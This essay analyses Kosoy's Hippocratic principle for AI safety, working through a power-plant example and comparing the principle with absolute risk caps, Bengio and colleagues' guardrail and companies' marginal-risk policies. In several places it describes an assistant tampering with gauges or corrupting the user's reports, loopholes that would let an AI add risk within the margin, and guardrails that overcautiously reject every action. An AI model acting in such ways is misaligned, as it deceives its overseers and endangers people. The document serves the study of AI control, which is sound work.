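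If Kosoy had taken the average first and the positive part afterwards, the plan would have passed easily. She could also have required the shortfall to be small in every universe, however improbable, much as Petrik and colleagues looked at the worst case among their candidate models. That would have stopped the assistant from doing almost anything new, because nearly any new command would be fatal in some imaginable universe. Her condition lies between the two. It counts improbable universes, but only in proportion to their probability. With ε at 0.01 and values between 0 and 1, the condition would allow the assistant to lose everything in a universe with a prior probability of 0.01, provided it had no shortfall anywhere else.

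Within a single universe, gains can still offset losses, because the positive part is taken after averaging over chance events. In the earlier example, the engineer scores a year of steady power at 0.9, a year with a long outage at 0.8 and a burst boiler at 0. If she has an outage every other year and never bursts the boiler, her expected score is 0.85. An assistant that prevents all the outages but has a 5.5 percent chance of bursting the boiler scores slightly more than 0.85. Its shortfall is therefore zero, so it satisfies the condition despite adding a substantial risk of catastrophe.

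*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) addresses a similar problem with averages over people. The policy with the best average result for a population may be worse than an alternative for some individuals, so the paper defines harm for each individual, by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Everyone in that average exists, and some people are made worse off while others gain. Kosoy's average is over possible universes, only one of which is real, so if the boiler is old, nobody receives the benefit the plan would have had with a modern one.

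### The condition holds whenever somebody looks

The event T can be a fixed moment, such as the thousandth command, or it can depend on what happens, such as the first time the pressure passes a red line or the end of the year, whichever comes first. T must happen with probability one, which excludes events that the AI could prevent. If T were the engineer's next inspection, an assistant could prevent it by locking the control room, and there would never be a moment at which to compare the two outcomes.

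Suppose an assistant takes the plant's feed pump apart in the morning to fit a better one. At noon the pump lies in pieces, and the engineer could not put it back together herself. She now values the plant at 0.5, compared with 0.8 if nobody had touched it. By evening the new pump is running and the value is 0.9. The plan would satisfy a condition that applied only in the evening. But Kosoy's condition also applies at noon, when the value is 0.3 lower than if nobody had touched the plant, so the plan fails unless ε is very large. The assistant could instead build the new pump beside the old one and switch over when it is ready.

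It makes sense to apply the condition at noon because T may be the end of the experiment. If a power cut stops the assistant at noon, or the engineer unplugs it, she is left with a dismantled pump. But the condition also rules out some worthwhile projects that can't safely avoid a bad intermediate stage.

The dismantled pump at noon is a serious problem if the engineer carries on alone, but only a few hours' inconvenience if the assistant carries on. Kosoy's definition does not specify who would be at the keyboard after that point. The dangerousness bound had assumed that the best policy according to the user's beliefs would take over. In the protocol Kosoy sketched with the principle, the user reports her prospects assuming she will continue alone. If V has that meaning, an assistant cannot satisfy the condition by making the plant depend on it, because V always measures how well the engineer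 would manage without the assistant.

The condition misses one kind of late harm because it compares the AI with a user who worked alone from the beginning. Suppose the plant would stay at a value of 0.7 under the engineer, and the assistant raises it to 0.9 in the first year. In the second year, the assistant could let it fall back to 0.7 without a shortfall. The engineer would have done better to switch the assistant off after the first year and keep the improvement, assuming she could maintain it. Kosoy later spoke of comparing, at any given moment, leaving the AI on with turning it off. That comparison would catch the decline in the second year, but the March 2021 inequality does not include it. The inequality therefore lets an AI use earlier gains to offset later losses, as the learner in a conservative bandit problem does with its budget.

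### The value is the user's own

V_υ depends on the universe υ because the AI does not know what the user wants. If the assistant keeps the lights on by running the boiler hot, it may have a shortfall in a universe where the engineer would have preferred a blackout, but none in a universe where she would accept the wear. Its uncertainty about her wishes therefore enters the calculation the same way as its uncertainty about the boiler.

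V is also different from the engineer's reports of how things are going. An assistant that tampers with the gauges, or persuades her that a cracked boiler is sound, improves her reports but does not change V. If V were defined as her reports, the AI could easily satisfy the condition by deceiving her. But much of the AI's evidence about V comes from her reports and behaviour, so corruption of that evidence remains a problem for any algorithm that tries to meet the condition.

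Kosoy describes V as the value of a state from the user's subjective point of view, which can mean two things. Suppose the assistant lets salt water into the boiler on Monday, the boiler will burst on Thursday, and the engineer notices nothing in between. If V is her opinion of the plant, errors included, there is no shortfall on Monday evening. If V is the value, by her standards, of the plant as it really is, there is already a shortfall. The difference does not matter in this case, because the condition also applies on Friday, when she knows about the damage. It matters for harm she never discovers. If the plant slowly poisons a river and she keeps believing the water is clean, this counts against the assistant only under the second meaning.

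### The version for catastrophes

The assistant that prevented outages but burst the boiler 5.5 percent of the time passed because the engineer's scores allowed steady power to make up for an explosion. Limiting catastrophe requires a V in which nothing makes up for it. Byrnes describes this general method of turning a performance guarantee into a safety guarantee. In a deliberately silly example, the objective is not to kill anyone, so an algorithm that provably scores well will provably not kill many people.

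Kosoy did not write out a separate inequality for catastrophes, but it follows from hers in a few steps. Let V be 1 if no catastrophe has happened by T, and 0 if one has. The expected value of V is then simply the probability that there has been no catastrophe. In a given universe, write P_user for the probability of a catastrophe by T if the user acts alone, and P_AI for the probability with the AI in charge. The user's expected value is 1 − P_user and the AI's is 1 − P_AI, so the difference between them is

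(1 − P_user) − (1 − P_AI) = P_AI − P_user

Putting this into Kosoy's inequality gives

for every T: E_{υ∼ζ} [ (P_AI − P_user)₊ ] ≤ ε

This states the relative limit exactly. The quantity in the brackets is the risk that the AI adds to the human baseline, and ε limits its average over the prior. More electricity can no longer offset a burst boiler, because V does not count electricity. Reducing one danger can still offset increasing another in the same universe. An assistant that removes a 1 percent risk of fire may add a 1 percent risk of explosion, if both count as catastrophes and the total probability of catastrophe by every T stays the same.

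The assistant usually does not know the baseline either. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely, one where the engineer's own risk is 1 percent a year and one where it is 5 percent. An assistant with a risk of 3 percent in both is as dangerous as the engineer on average. But it adds 2 percentage points in the universe where she is careful, and its improvement in the other does not offset this, so its expected added risk is 1 percentage point. It therefore fails the test if the margin is 0.1 percentage points (ε = 0.001). To pass, it has to find out how careful she is or be careful enough for the stricter case.

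The limit also applies to when the AI takes its risks. If the engineer's 1 percent risk is spread evenly over the year, only about 0.003 percentage points fall on the first day. An assistant that takes a single 1 percent risk that day and none afterwards has the same total risk for the year as she does, but by the end of the first day it has added almost a full percentage point, about ten times the margin.

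The two unlabelled keys are a useful test of the inequality, because the algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper failed on them once the engineer could make mistakes. In each universe, that algorithm bursts the boiler half the time, while the engineer bursts it once in 1,000 times. The algorithm therefore adds 49.9 percentage points of expected risk, more than any reasonable margin would permit. An assistant that lets the engineer press first adds no risk. If the boiler survives, the assistant knows which key is safe and can press it from then on without making her occasional mistake.

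### What a small average guarantees

A limit on the average added risk is weaker than a limit in every universe. By Markov's inequality, the universes in which the AI adds more than some amount c to the risk of catastrophe have a combined prior probability of at most ε/c. If their combined probability were greater, they alone would contribute more than c × ε/c = ε to the average, and the AI would violate the condition.

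With ε = 0.001, universes in which the AI adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe have a combined probability of at most 2 percent, and those in which it adds more than 50 points have at most 0.2 percent. These bounds can't be made much tighter without further assumptions. For example, suppose a universe has a prior probability of 0.001 and the user would have been safe in it. An AI that is certain to cause a catastrophe there and adds no risk elsewhere has an expected added risk of exactly 0.001.

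The same reasoning applies to the universe that matters most, the true one. If it has a prior probability of w, its contribution to the average is w times the risk that the AI adds there. That product cannot exceed ε, so

added risk in the true universe ≤ ε/w

If an assistant starts with 1,000 equally likely universes and a margin of 0.001, ε/w is 1. The guarantee is then empty, since it would allow the assistant to burst the boiler for certain in any one of them. To keep the added risk to 1 percentage point or less in each universe, ε has to be 0.00001 or less. Kosoy asks only that ε be "sufficiently small", but it has to be small relative to w. A richer prior is more likely to include the true universe but tends to give it less probability, so it needs a smaller margin. If the prior leaves out the true universe, w is zero and the inequality alone puts no limit on the added risk at the actual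 plant.

### Whose beliefs count

Kosoy's verbal statement refers to the user's beliefs, but the average in her inequality uses ζ, the AI's prior, which can differ from those beliefs. Suppose the assistant could open a new valve. Opening it would gain 0.1 if the valve is sound and lose 0.5 if it is faulty. The assistant gives the valve a 99 percent chance of being sound, so the expected shortfall is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and opening the valve satisfies the inequality with ε = 0.01. The engineer gives the valve a 50 percent chance of being sound, so by her beliefs, opening it changes the expected value by 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.2.

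The most direct way to match the AI's prior to the user's beliefs would be to use those beliefs as the prior. But nobody knows how to write down everything an engineer believes about her plant, so the AI has to learn her beliefs along with everything else. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the advisor's beliefs are calibrated, which would connect them to the AI's prior. Among all the universes in which the engineer holds a particular set of beliefs, the prior should spread its probability over the possible plants exactly as those beliefs do. For example, among the universes in which she gives the valve a 50 percent chance of being sound, it should be sound in half, measured by prior probability.

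If this holds, the inequality limits how much worse off the engineer can expect the assistant to make her. Let the group also fix her habits and values, and let w now be its prior probability. The group contributes w times its average shortfall to the total, and the total is at most ε, so its average shortfall is at most ε/w. Because of calibration, she would calculate the same average herself if she knew how the assistant was going to behave. So by her own beliefs, the assistant makes her worse off by at most ε/w on average. If the AI gave a prior probability of 0.1 to her being the kind of user she is, and ε is 0.001, the limit is 0.01.

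This argument depends on the positive part. Without it, a large gain for users who believe or want something else could offset a loss to the engineer who is actually using the AI. Even someone who accepts the informal wording as it stands therefore has a reason to use the stricter inequality, because it protects whichever user turns out to be the real one.

The informal principle and the inequality still treat the user's own gambles differently. If the engineer shares the assistant's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the modern and old boilers, then running the boiler hot is worth 0.15 by her own beliefs. Doing so would help her, so the informal principle allows it. The inequality forbids it as long as the two boilers belong to separate universes. But one can also describe her uncertainty as a single universe in which chance decides, with those probabilities, which kind of boiler the plant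 has. The inequality then averages the gain and the loss together and allows the plan. The 2017 essay combines an advisor's beliefs into one environment in this way.

Whether the inequality matches the principle's wording therefore depends on which uncertainties the designer treats as differences between universes. If each universe represents one possible user, with her beliefs built into its environment, the inequality matches the wording apart from the margin, and she can benefit from bets she considers favourable. If each universe is also a complete hypothesis about the plant, the AI has to avoid losses she would gladly have risked. Kosoy's definitions fit the second reading more naturally, because ζ is a prior over universes and each universe has its own environment. However, Kosoy's later remark about the range of values and priors that the user might plausibly have fits the first.

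### Always delegating

An AI that delegates every action to the engineer satisfies the inequality however little it knows. The engineer types every command, so the two terms in the brackets are equal in every universe and at every T, and the shortfall is zero. Such an AI would be useless, but it would satisfy the inequality even with ε set to zero.

Kosoy therefore treats the principle as a constraint on an AI that tries to maximize the user's expected utility. The AI does not know the user's utility function, so it averages over the same prior ζ, and it considers only policies that satisfy the principle. Gains count in full towards expected utility. In the example of the two boilers, four possible policies compare as follows, assuming that the assistant can learn the boiler's age by watching the engineer for a while without any loss of utility.

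| Assistant's policy | Modern boiler (0.9) | Old boiler (0.1) | Average net gain | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the boiler hot at once | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Run it hot with probability 1/3, otherwise delegate throughout | +0.07 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Always delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate until the boiler's age is clear, then run it hot only if it is modern | +0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

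With ε at 0.01, the first policy fails and the other three pass. The last is also the best of the four by the assistant's own aim, so the constraint doesn't reduce the expected gain here. This depends on the engineer's behaviour revealing information about the boiler. If it revealed nothing, the assistant could do no better than the second of the four policies, and the constraint would reduce the expected gain by two-thirds.

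How much an AI gives up by always delegating depends on how good its user is. In an example Kosoy worked out for the earlier delegative setting, the advisor often takes an inferior action and, working alone, is guaranteed only a little more than half of the attainable value. An agent that learns from the same advisor eventually obtains nearly all of it.

For the trivial solution to work in practice, delegation must also have no side effects. The baseline is an engineer who works alone, and she may behave differently when an AI hands each command back to her. She might react more slowly because she waits to see whether the AI will act, or lose her skill over months in which it usually does. The 2017 theorem can include a fixed penalty for each delegation, which would account for the interruption. A gradual change in the engineer is harder to include, because the AI would have to keep comparing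 itself with the engineer as she would have been without it.

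## Why compare with the human instead of capping the risk

Safety engineers usually cap the risk itself. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that a society can set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of a given size and require developers to show that they stay below it. For the power plant, an absolute limit of this kind would be

P_AI ≤ δ

where P_AI is the probability of catastrophe with the AI in charge and δ (delta) is a fixed figure, say 1 percent a year. When only one universe is possible, Kosoy's relative limit reduces to P_AI ≤ P_user + ε. With ε at 0.1 percentage points, the two limits can disagree in either direction.

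### Where the two limits disagree

Suppose the boiler is old and cracked, and the engineer working alone has a 20 percent chance of bursting it this year. An assistant that reads the sensors more closely could reduce this to 12 percent. The relative limit allows the assistant to take over because 12 percent is below the human baseline, but the cap of δ = 1 percent forbids it. If no policy can get the risk below 12 percent, the cap rules out every policy, and the engineer carries on with a 20 percent risk.

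Now suppose that the boiler is new and the engineer is careful, so the baseline risk is 0.01 percent. An assistant that runs the boiler hot raises the risk to 0.9 percent. This is still under the cap, although an explosion is now ninety times as likely. The assistant exceeds the relative limit, because it adds 0.89 percentage points of risk and the margin is 0.1.

| Human baseline | Risk with the AI | Within the cap of 1%? | Within the baseline plus 0.1 points? |
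|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | No | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

In the last row the baseline is one in a million, and the assistant multiplies it by a thousand without breaking either limit. An additive margin gives little protection when the baseline is far below it. A multiplier like the one for quantilizers would be stricter here but useless for the cracked boiler, where ten times the baseline is more than 100 percent. A designer could require both the margin and the multiplier, but would then have to know a tiny baseline accurately. It takes about three million plant-years without an accident to show from the accident record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a risk is below one in a million a year.

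An absolute limit also depends on which catastrophes count. If every burst boiler counts, whoever causes it, an assistant that switches itself off can still exceed the cap, because the engineer may burst the boiler alone. If only the burst boilers that the assistant causes count, the cap needs a definition of "cause". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise. Many definitions of causation compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so a cap that uses one of them still needs a baseline.

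### What it takes to check each limit

Checking an absolute limit requires an upper bound on P_AI, but no information about how well the engineer would manage alone. This is easy when the world is small and known. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent collects rewards but must keep its expected total cost under a limit. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1, can happen only once, and nothing else has a cost, then the expected total cost is the probability of catastrophe. When the number of states is finite and the true transition probabilities are known, standard methods find the best policy within the limit. An agent that doesn't yet know those probabilities must stay within the limit while it learns them.

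We can sometimes check the relative limit without knowing which commands are dangerous. Suppose the assistant's and the engineer's choices can be paired so that they differ with probability at most d at each command. Over n commands, the probability that they ever differ is at most n · d, so the probability of any event, including a burst boiler, differs by at most n · d between the assistant and the engineer. For 1,000 commands and a margin of 0.001, d can be at most one in a million, so the assistant can do only a little more than imitate the engineer. An assistant that departs further from the engineer's habits needs evidence about the consequences.

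A strict enough cap on total risk also keeps the assistant within the relative limit. If the probability of catastrophe with the assistant, P_AI, is at most 0.1 percent, the assistant can't add more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from any user acting alone. The relative limit therefore only matters to a designer who can't show that the total risk is that low.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to show that AI systems in the open world are *guaranteed safe*, meaning that each comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* certifies that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of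 a violation. They think the specification should express society's tolerance for risk, which people would ideally decide through collective deliberation. Kosoy's principle instead uses the values and beliefs of a single user.

Their case for this approach is that testing can't provide enough assurance, because testers may miss a flaw and conditions change after deployment. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

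The world model is the hard part, especially where it has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anybody can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and making it check the specification against every one. At the plant, a proof would have to hold whether the engineer is alert, tired or absent. This works well for a cap, which only requires bounding the worst case. For the relative limit, the verifier would also have to work out how the engineer would do alone in each case, because an assistant that reduces risk when the engineer is tired may add risk when the engineer is alert.

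A proof about a model is also only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a probability of at most e of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)ⁿ. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong each day, a flawless proof guarantees only a 96.4 percent chance that the policy will meet its specification for a year, which isn't enough to establish a 1 percent cap on risk.

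Researchers have yet to build such guarantees for general-purpose systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority but describes them as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes an agent that learns both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that better prediction alone will not be enough, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

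### A bound on harm from plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied a verifier, a separate guardrail that rejects an AI's proposed action if the probability of harm is above a threshold. The true probability depends on how the world works, which nobody knows, so they looked for an upper bound on it that a learner could, in principle, compute from its data.

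Averaging the risk over theories does not give an upper bound on the true risk. Suppose ten theories are equally plausible, and one implies that a command will certainly burst the boiler while the other nine imply that it is harmless. The average risk is 10 percent, but if the first theory is right, the true risk is 100 percent. The highest risk under any plausible theory is an upper bound as long as the true theory is one of them. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for deciding which theories still count as plausible.

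Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it implies, and selects the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory is the most probable, the selected theory must imply at least as much harm as the true one, because its product is at least as large and its own probability is no larger. With probability one, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, but the theorem does not specify how much data this takes. The independence assumption also fails at a plant, where each command changes what happens next.

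The second result drops independence. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory, and f the chance the designer will accept that the bound ever fails. With a probability of at least 1 − f, the learner's probability for the true theory never falls below f · w, however long it runs. The designer picks a number α smaller than f · w. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − f, at every moment and for every action,

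true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

With 1,000 initially equally likely theories and f at 1 percent, α must be below 0.00001. The guardrail must then keep checking actions against theories that the data have made nearly 100,000 times less probable than their rivals, and any one of these theories can block an action.

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. Kosoy's inequality requires the same if it is to protect the actual plant. The theorem also assumes exact probabilities, which usually take far too much computation to obtain, and some source of information about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues consider what happens if that source breaks. The theories "the boiler was damaged" and "the log recorded damage" fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the log. After that, the second theory fits better,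 although it is wrong. With a small α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the tampering. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

The threshold applies to one action at a time, and small risks add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10 percent risk, together give a 93 percent chance of disaster. At one command a minute, the threshold would have to be about two in a hundred million to keep the total risk over a year under 1 percent. The definition of harm must also include later effects. If only an explosion counts as harm, the guardrail will pass the command that lets in salt water on Monday.

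The experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten visible features, present or absent at random, and a hidden list determined which features were worth a point. Pulling a lever gave a reward equal to its points plus random noise. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, learned from each reward and favoured the levers it expected to give the highest rewards. If a reward went above a certain level, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the best levers were also the most dangerous. The experiment ran for 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each.

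A guardrail that was given the true probabilities almost eliminated explosions when its threshold was strict, though not at a threshold of 10 percent. One that used the plain average over theories prevented all explosions at strict thresholds but allowed many at loose ones. With α near 1, the guardrail from the second result rejected little, and the machine often exploded. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. In between, it did about as well as the plain average. Each of the 1,024 lists starts with a probability of about 0.001, so the theorem applies only if α is smaller than that. At such small values, the guardrail prevented explosions mainly by rejecting nearly every pull.

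When the guardrail rejected every lever, the episode ended and nobody was worse off. Stopping is not safe in a plant where the water level is falling, because the boiler will burst if nothing is done. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. If the guardrail could hand control to a person, the options would no longer be limited to a risky command or no command.

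### Running the AI or waiting for a better one

Kosoy motivated the relative requirement by considering builders who have a Hippocratic AI and must choose between running it and thinking further about other designs. She argued that, by the principle itself, running it is at least as good as thinking further, from the builders' subjective point of view. A cap does not guarantee this, because an AI with a risk of 0.9 percent satisfies the cap, yet running it could still be far worse than waiting.

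The argument is so short because thinking about other designs is one of the things a user might do alone. It therefore works only if the human baseline includes the search. Suppose the engineer's usual routine has a value of 0.70, and in the evenings she works on a better assistant. She has a 30 percent chance of success, which would raise the value to 0.95. Waiting is then worth

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775

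If she has to give up her evening work to run the present assistant, and it delivers 0.72, running it is better than her routine but worse than waiting. If the universes in the assistant's prior include only the plant and the keyboard, the assistant passes the test and Kosoy's conclusion is false. If they also include the evening work, the conclusion holds, but this assistant fails the test by 0.055. The more promising the search is, the harder it is for any AI to pass.

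The engineer can continue her search while the assistant runs. If she keeps working in the evenings, she keeps her 30 percent chance, and the total rises to 0.789. But the plant's owner might cancel her project because an assistant is already in place. Kosoy's inequality counts this as a loss if V measures the engineer's prospects, including her chance of building something better, but not if V measures only the condition of the boiler.

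The baseline is also what the user would do, which may differ from the best she could do. Perhaps the engineer, left alone, would lose patience and install an untested design with a 20 percent chance of destroying the plant. An AI with a 12 percent risk is safer than that. But once she notices her impatience, she can test the design properly, and the argument doesn't show that the AI is better than a careful search. She also has to be confident that the AI is Hippocratic. If she is 95 percent sure, and would lose the whole 0.70 if it isn't, running it carries an expected loss of 0.035, which the expected benefit has to outweigh.

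All of this relies on the engineer's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If she believes her yearly risk is 20 percent when it is 1 percent, an assistant with a 12 percent risk looks like an improvement but makes an explosion twelve times as likely. If she makes the opposite mistake, she leaves a helpful assistant switched off. Kosoy's 2017 essay avoided the problem by assuming that the advisor's beliefs are calibrated. One can reply that anyone who decides whether to run an AI has only their own beliefs to go on. That is a reasonable answer to the engineer, but her mistake would also hurt the people who live next to the plant.

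### High baselines and other people

The main worry is that a relative limit permits a lot of risk in a dangerous world. If other people are building dangerous AI and the probability of catastrophe is already 20 percent, an AI that raises it to 20.1 percent is within the limit.

How much this permits depends on where the 20 percent comes from. Suppose there is a background risk b that neither the user nor the AI can affect. On top of it, and independently of it, the user's own conduct would cause a catastrophe with probability u, and the AI's with probability a. The background risk appears on both sides of the comparison, so

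P_AI − P_user = (1 − b) · (a − u)

The AI may therefore exceed the user's own risk by at most ε/(1 − b). Other people's recklessness loosens this limit noticeably only when it already makes catastrophe almost certain. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the limit is 0.125 points at a background risk of 20 percent, and still only 1 point at 90 percent.

The limit becomes loose much sooner if the user is reckless. If a company acting alone would release a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, its Hippocratic AI is allowed to impose the same risk on everybody. Rivals' progress can also loosen the limit by pushing the company to take risks it would otherwise have avoided. And because removing one danger can offset adding another, an AI that cut a background risk from 20 percent to 8 percent could add 12 percentage points of its own and still satisfy the principle.

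The people who bear the risk may have had no say in it. V is the user's valuation, so an owner who doesn't mind endangering the town gets an assistant that is allowed to endanger it as much as the owner would. Margins also add up when many people use assistants. If 1,000 assistants each add an independent 0.1 percent chance of the same global catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes it is 63 percent, even though each stays within its margin.

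A cap isn't always better for the town. In the cracked boiler case, a cap leaves the residents with a 20 percent risk when they could have had 12 percent. They would have a stronger complaint if the assistant could have cut the risk to 5 percent at a modest cost but left it at 20 because the user preferred cheap electricity. The relative limit allows that, and only the user's concern for the town would prevent it.

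### Marginal risk in company policies

AI companies have met the same problem in their own safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now treats this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

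The policy therefore allows *marginal risk analysis*, which Anthropic defines as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the first version with these rules, notes that the company's risk reports must assess both overall and marginal risk.

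Anthropic returns to an absolute standard if it is clearly ahead. When it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to the newsletter article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This could change soon, as Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still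 applies the framework's threshold for critical cyber capabilities to a new model.

Like the Hippocratic principle, these clauses compare a developer's risk with a baseline above zero. But their baseline is the rest of the industry, while Kosoy's is the person whom the AI serves. The company itself judges the comparison, and neither clause sets a numerical margin. Under these clauses, a company that adds 5 percentage points of risk to a background of 20 percent could describe its contribution as relatively small. It would fail Kosoy's inequality with any reasonable margin, unless it could show that the world would have been about as dangerous without its system. Anthropic's argument about who would set the pace is a claim of this kind, and it depends on the evidence for what competitors would do.

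Anthropic's policy also contains a baseline that cannot rise. One of its thresholds applies to models that could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise", so later progress by other developers doesn't make a new model look harmless. A designer could freeze the baseline in the Hippocratic principle in the same way, but it would then work like a cap. If the engineer's risk was 1 percent when the boiler was new, an assistant held to 1.1 percent could not take over the cracked boiler, even to reduce its risk from 20 percent to 12.

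### Using both limits

Requiring both limits at once would stop the assistant from multiplying the careful engineer's risk by ninety. But it fails for the cracked boiler, because no policy meets the cap, and even delegating every command leaves the risk at 20 percent. A workable combination could always apply the relative limit, apply the cap whenever some policy can meet it, and otherwise require the lowest achievable risk. The assistant could then take over at a 12 percent risk only if 5 percent were unachievable. Taken literally, though, this rule would require the assistant to give up any amount of electricity for a tiny reduction in risk, so somebody would have to decide how much safety is worth at those risk levels.

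Another option is to set different limits depending on who bears the risk. The engineer may risk her own equipment, and the relative limit respects that choice. A regulator could cap the risk of an explosion that would reach the town. If the assistant found that neither it nor the engineer could meet the cap, it would have to alert the regulator, since returning control to her would not make the town any safer.

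The two limits can also work together while the assistant is running. A guardrail like that of Bengio and colleagues could check each command the assistant proposes, and the assistant could delegate to the engineer whenever the guardrail rejects them all. An overcautious guardrail would then reduce efficiency somewhat but would not leave the boiler unattended. The engineer might still type a dangerous command herself, but that risk is already part of the baseline. The added risk comes from commands that pass the check and from any unfamiliar state they leave the plant in when she takes over.

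## 2021: a protocol built to meet the principle

An AI that delegates every command satisfies Kosoy's inequality but does no work. To show that a useful AI could satisfy the inequality too, Kosoy outlined a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning (HTDL, sometimes HDTL) alongside the principle in March 2021. The AI briefly takes control, does something the user might have done anyway, and then hands control back. If the user's prospects have improved, the AI can repeat this from the better position.

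The protocol carries out a plan that Kosoy mentioned in her earlier work on quantilization in Markov decision processes. Her 2019 theorem required an advisor who never enters a trap. She suggested using the advisor's policy as the quantilizer's trusted policy, which the AI would learn by watching the advisor. The advisor could then have a small chance of entering a trap, and the AI's guarantee would weaken in proportion to that chance. HTDL adds the user's forecasts to this idea.

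### The user's timeline

Kosoy describes the protocol for a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence system against malign AI. Suppose the old boiler at the power plant is wearing out and the engineer has to replace it. She succeeds if the new boiler is running before the old one bursts, and fails otherwise.

At every moment she reports a *timeline*. For any future time t, it gives the probability that she will have succeeded by then and the probability that she will have failed, assuming that she carries on alone. Today her timeline looks like this:

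| Time from now | Succeeded | Failed | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| One year | 4% | 20% | 76% |
| Eventually | 10% | 90% | 0% |

At first the assistant mostly delegates to her and watches. It learns what she tends to do in each situation and what she tends to report some time afterwards. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes points out that both are ordinary prediction problems, because the assistant later sees the right answers and can correct itself. In time it may predict how her choices affect her reports better than she can. For example, it might learn that her prognosis always improves a few days after she inspects the welds, which she rarely does.

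If the assistant did whatever made the engineer most optimistic, it might send a command that makes the pressure gauges read low. Kosoy therefore counts the task as failed from the moment the engineer's reports become corrupt, whatever she reports afterward. Her 0.1 percent chance of failing this week then includes the chance that she would corrupt her own reports while working alone, for example by setting the gauges wrongly.

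### One manoeuvre

Kosoy calls each short period of AI control a manoeuvre. With a manoeuvre of one week, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The engineer reports her timeline.
2. The assistant considers the plans she might follow this week, and how likely she would be to follow each one. A plan says what to type in every situation that could come up.
3. For each plan, it predicts the chance of eventual success that she would report at the end of the week.
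4. It quantilizes over these plans at a fraction φ, ranking them by the predicted reports.
5. It carries out that plan for the week and returns control to her. If her new timeline still shows little risk of failing soon, it can start again from step 1.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, was puzzled by the word "quantilizing" here, because he saw neither a base distribution nor a way to rank the actions. Kosoy replied that the user's policy is the base distribution, and that actions are ranked by the success probability the user will report at the end of the manoeuvre. The assistant can therefore rank plans without knowing the engineer's utility function.

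Since the assistant draws its actions from her policy, it types only commands that she might type. It also accounts for how often she takes each action, which the 2019 algorithm ignored.

### The bound on corruption

Let q be the probability that the engineer's reports become corrupt this week if she works alone. (Kosoy writes it as ε, the letter that also stands for the margin in her inequality.) Quantilizing makes any bad event at most 1/φ times as likely, so

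probability of corruption under the assistant ≤ q/φ

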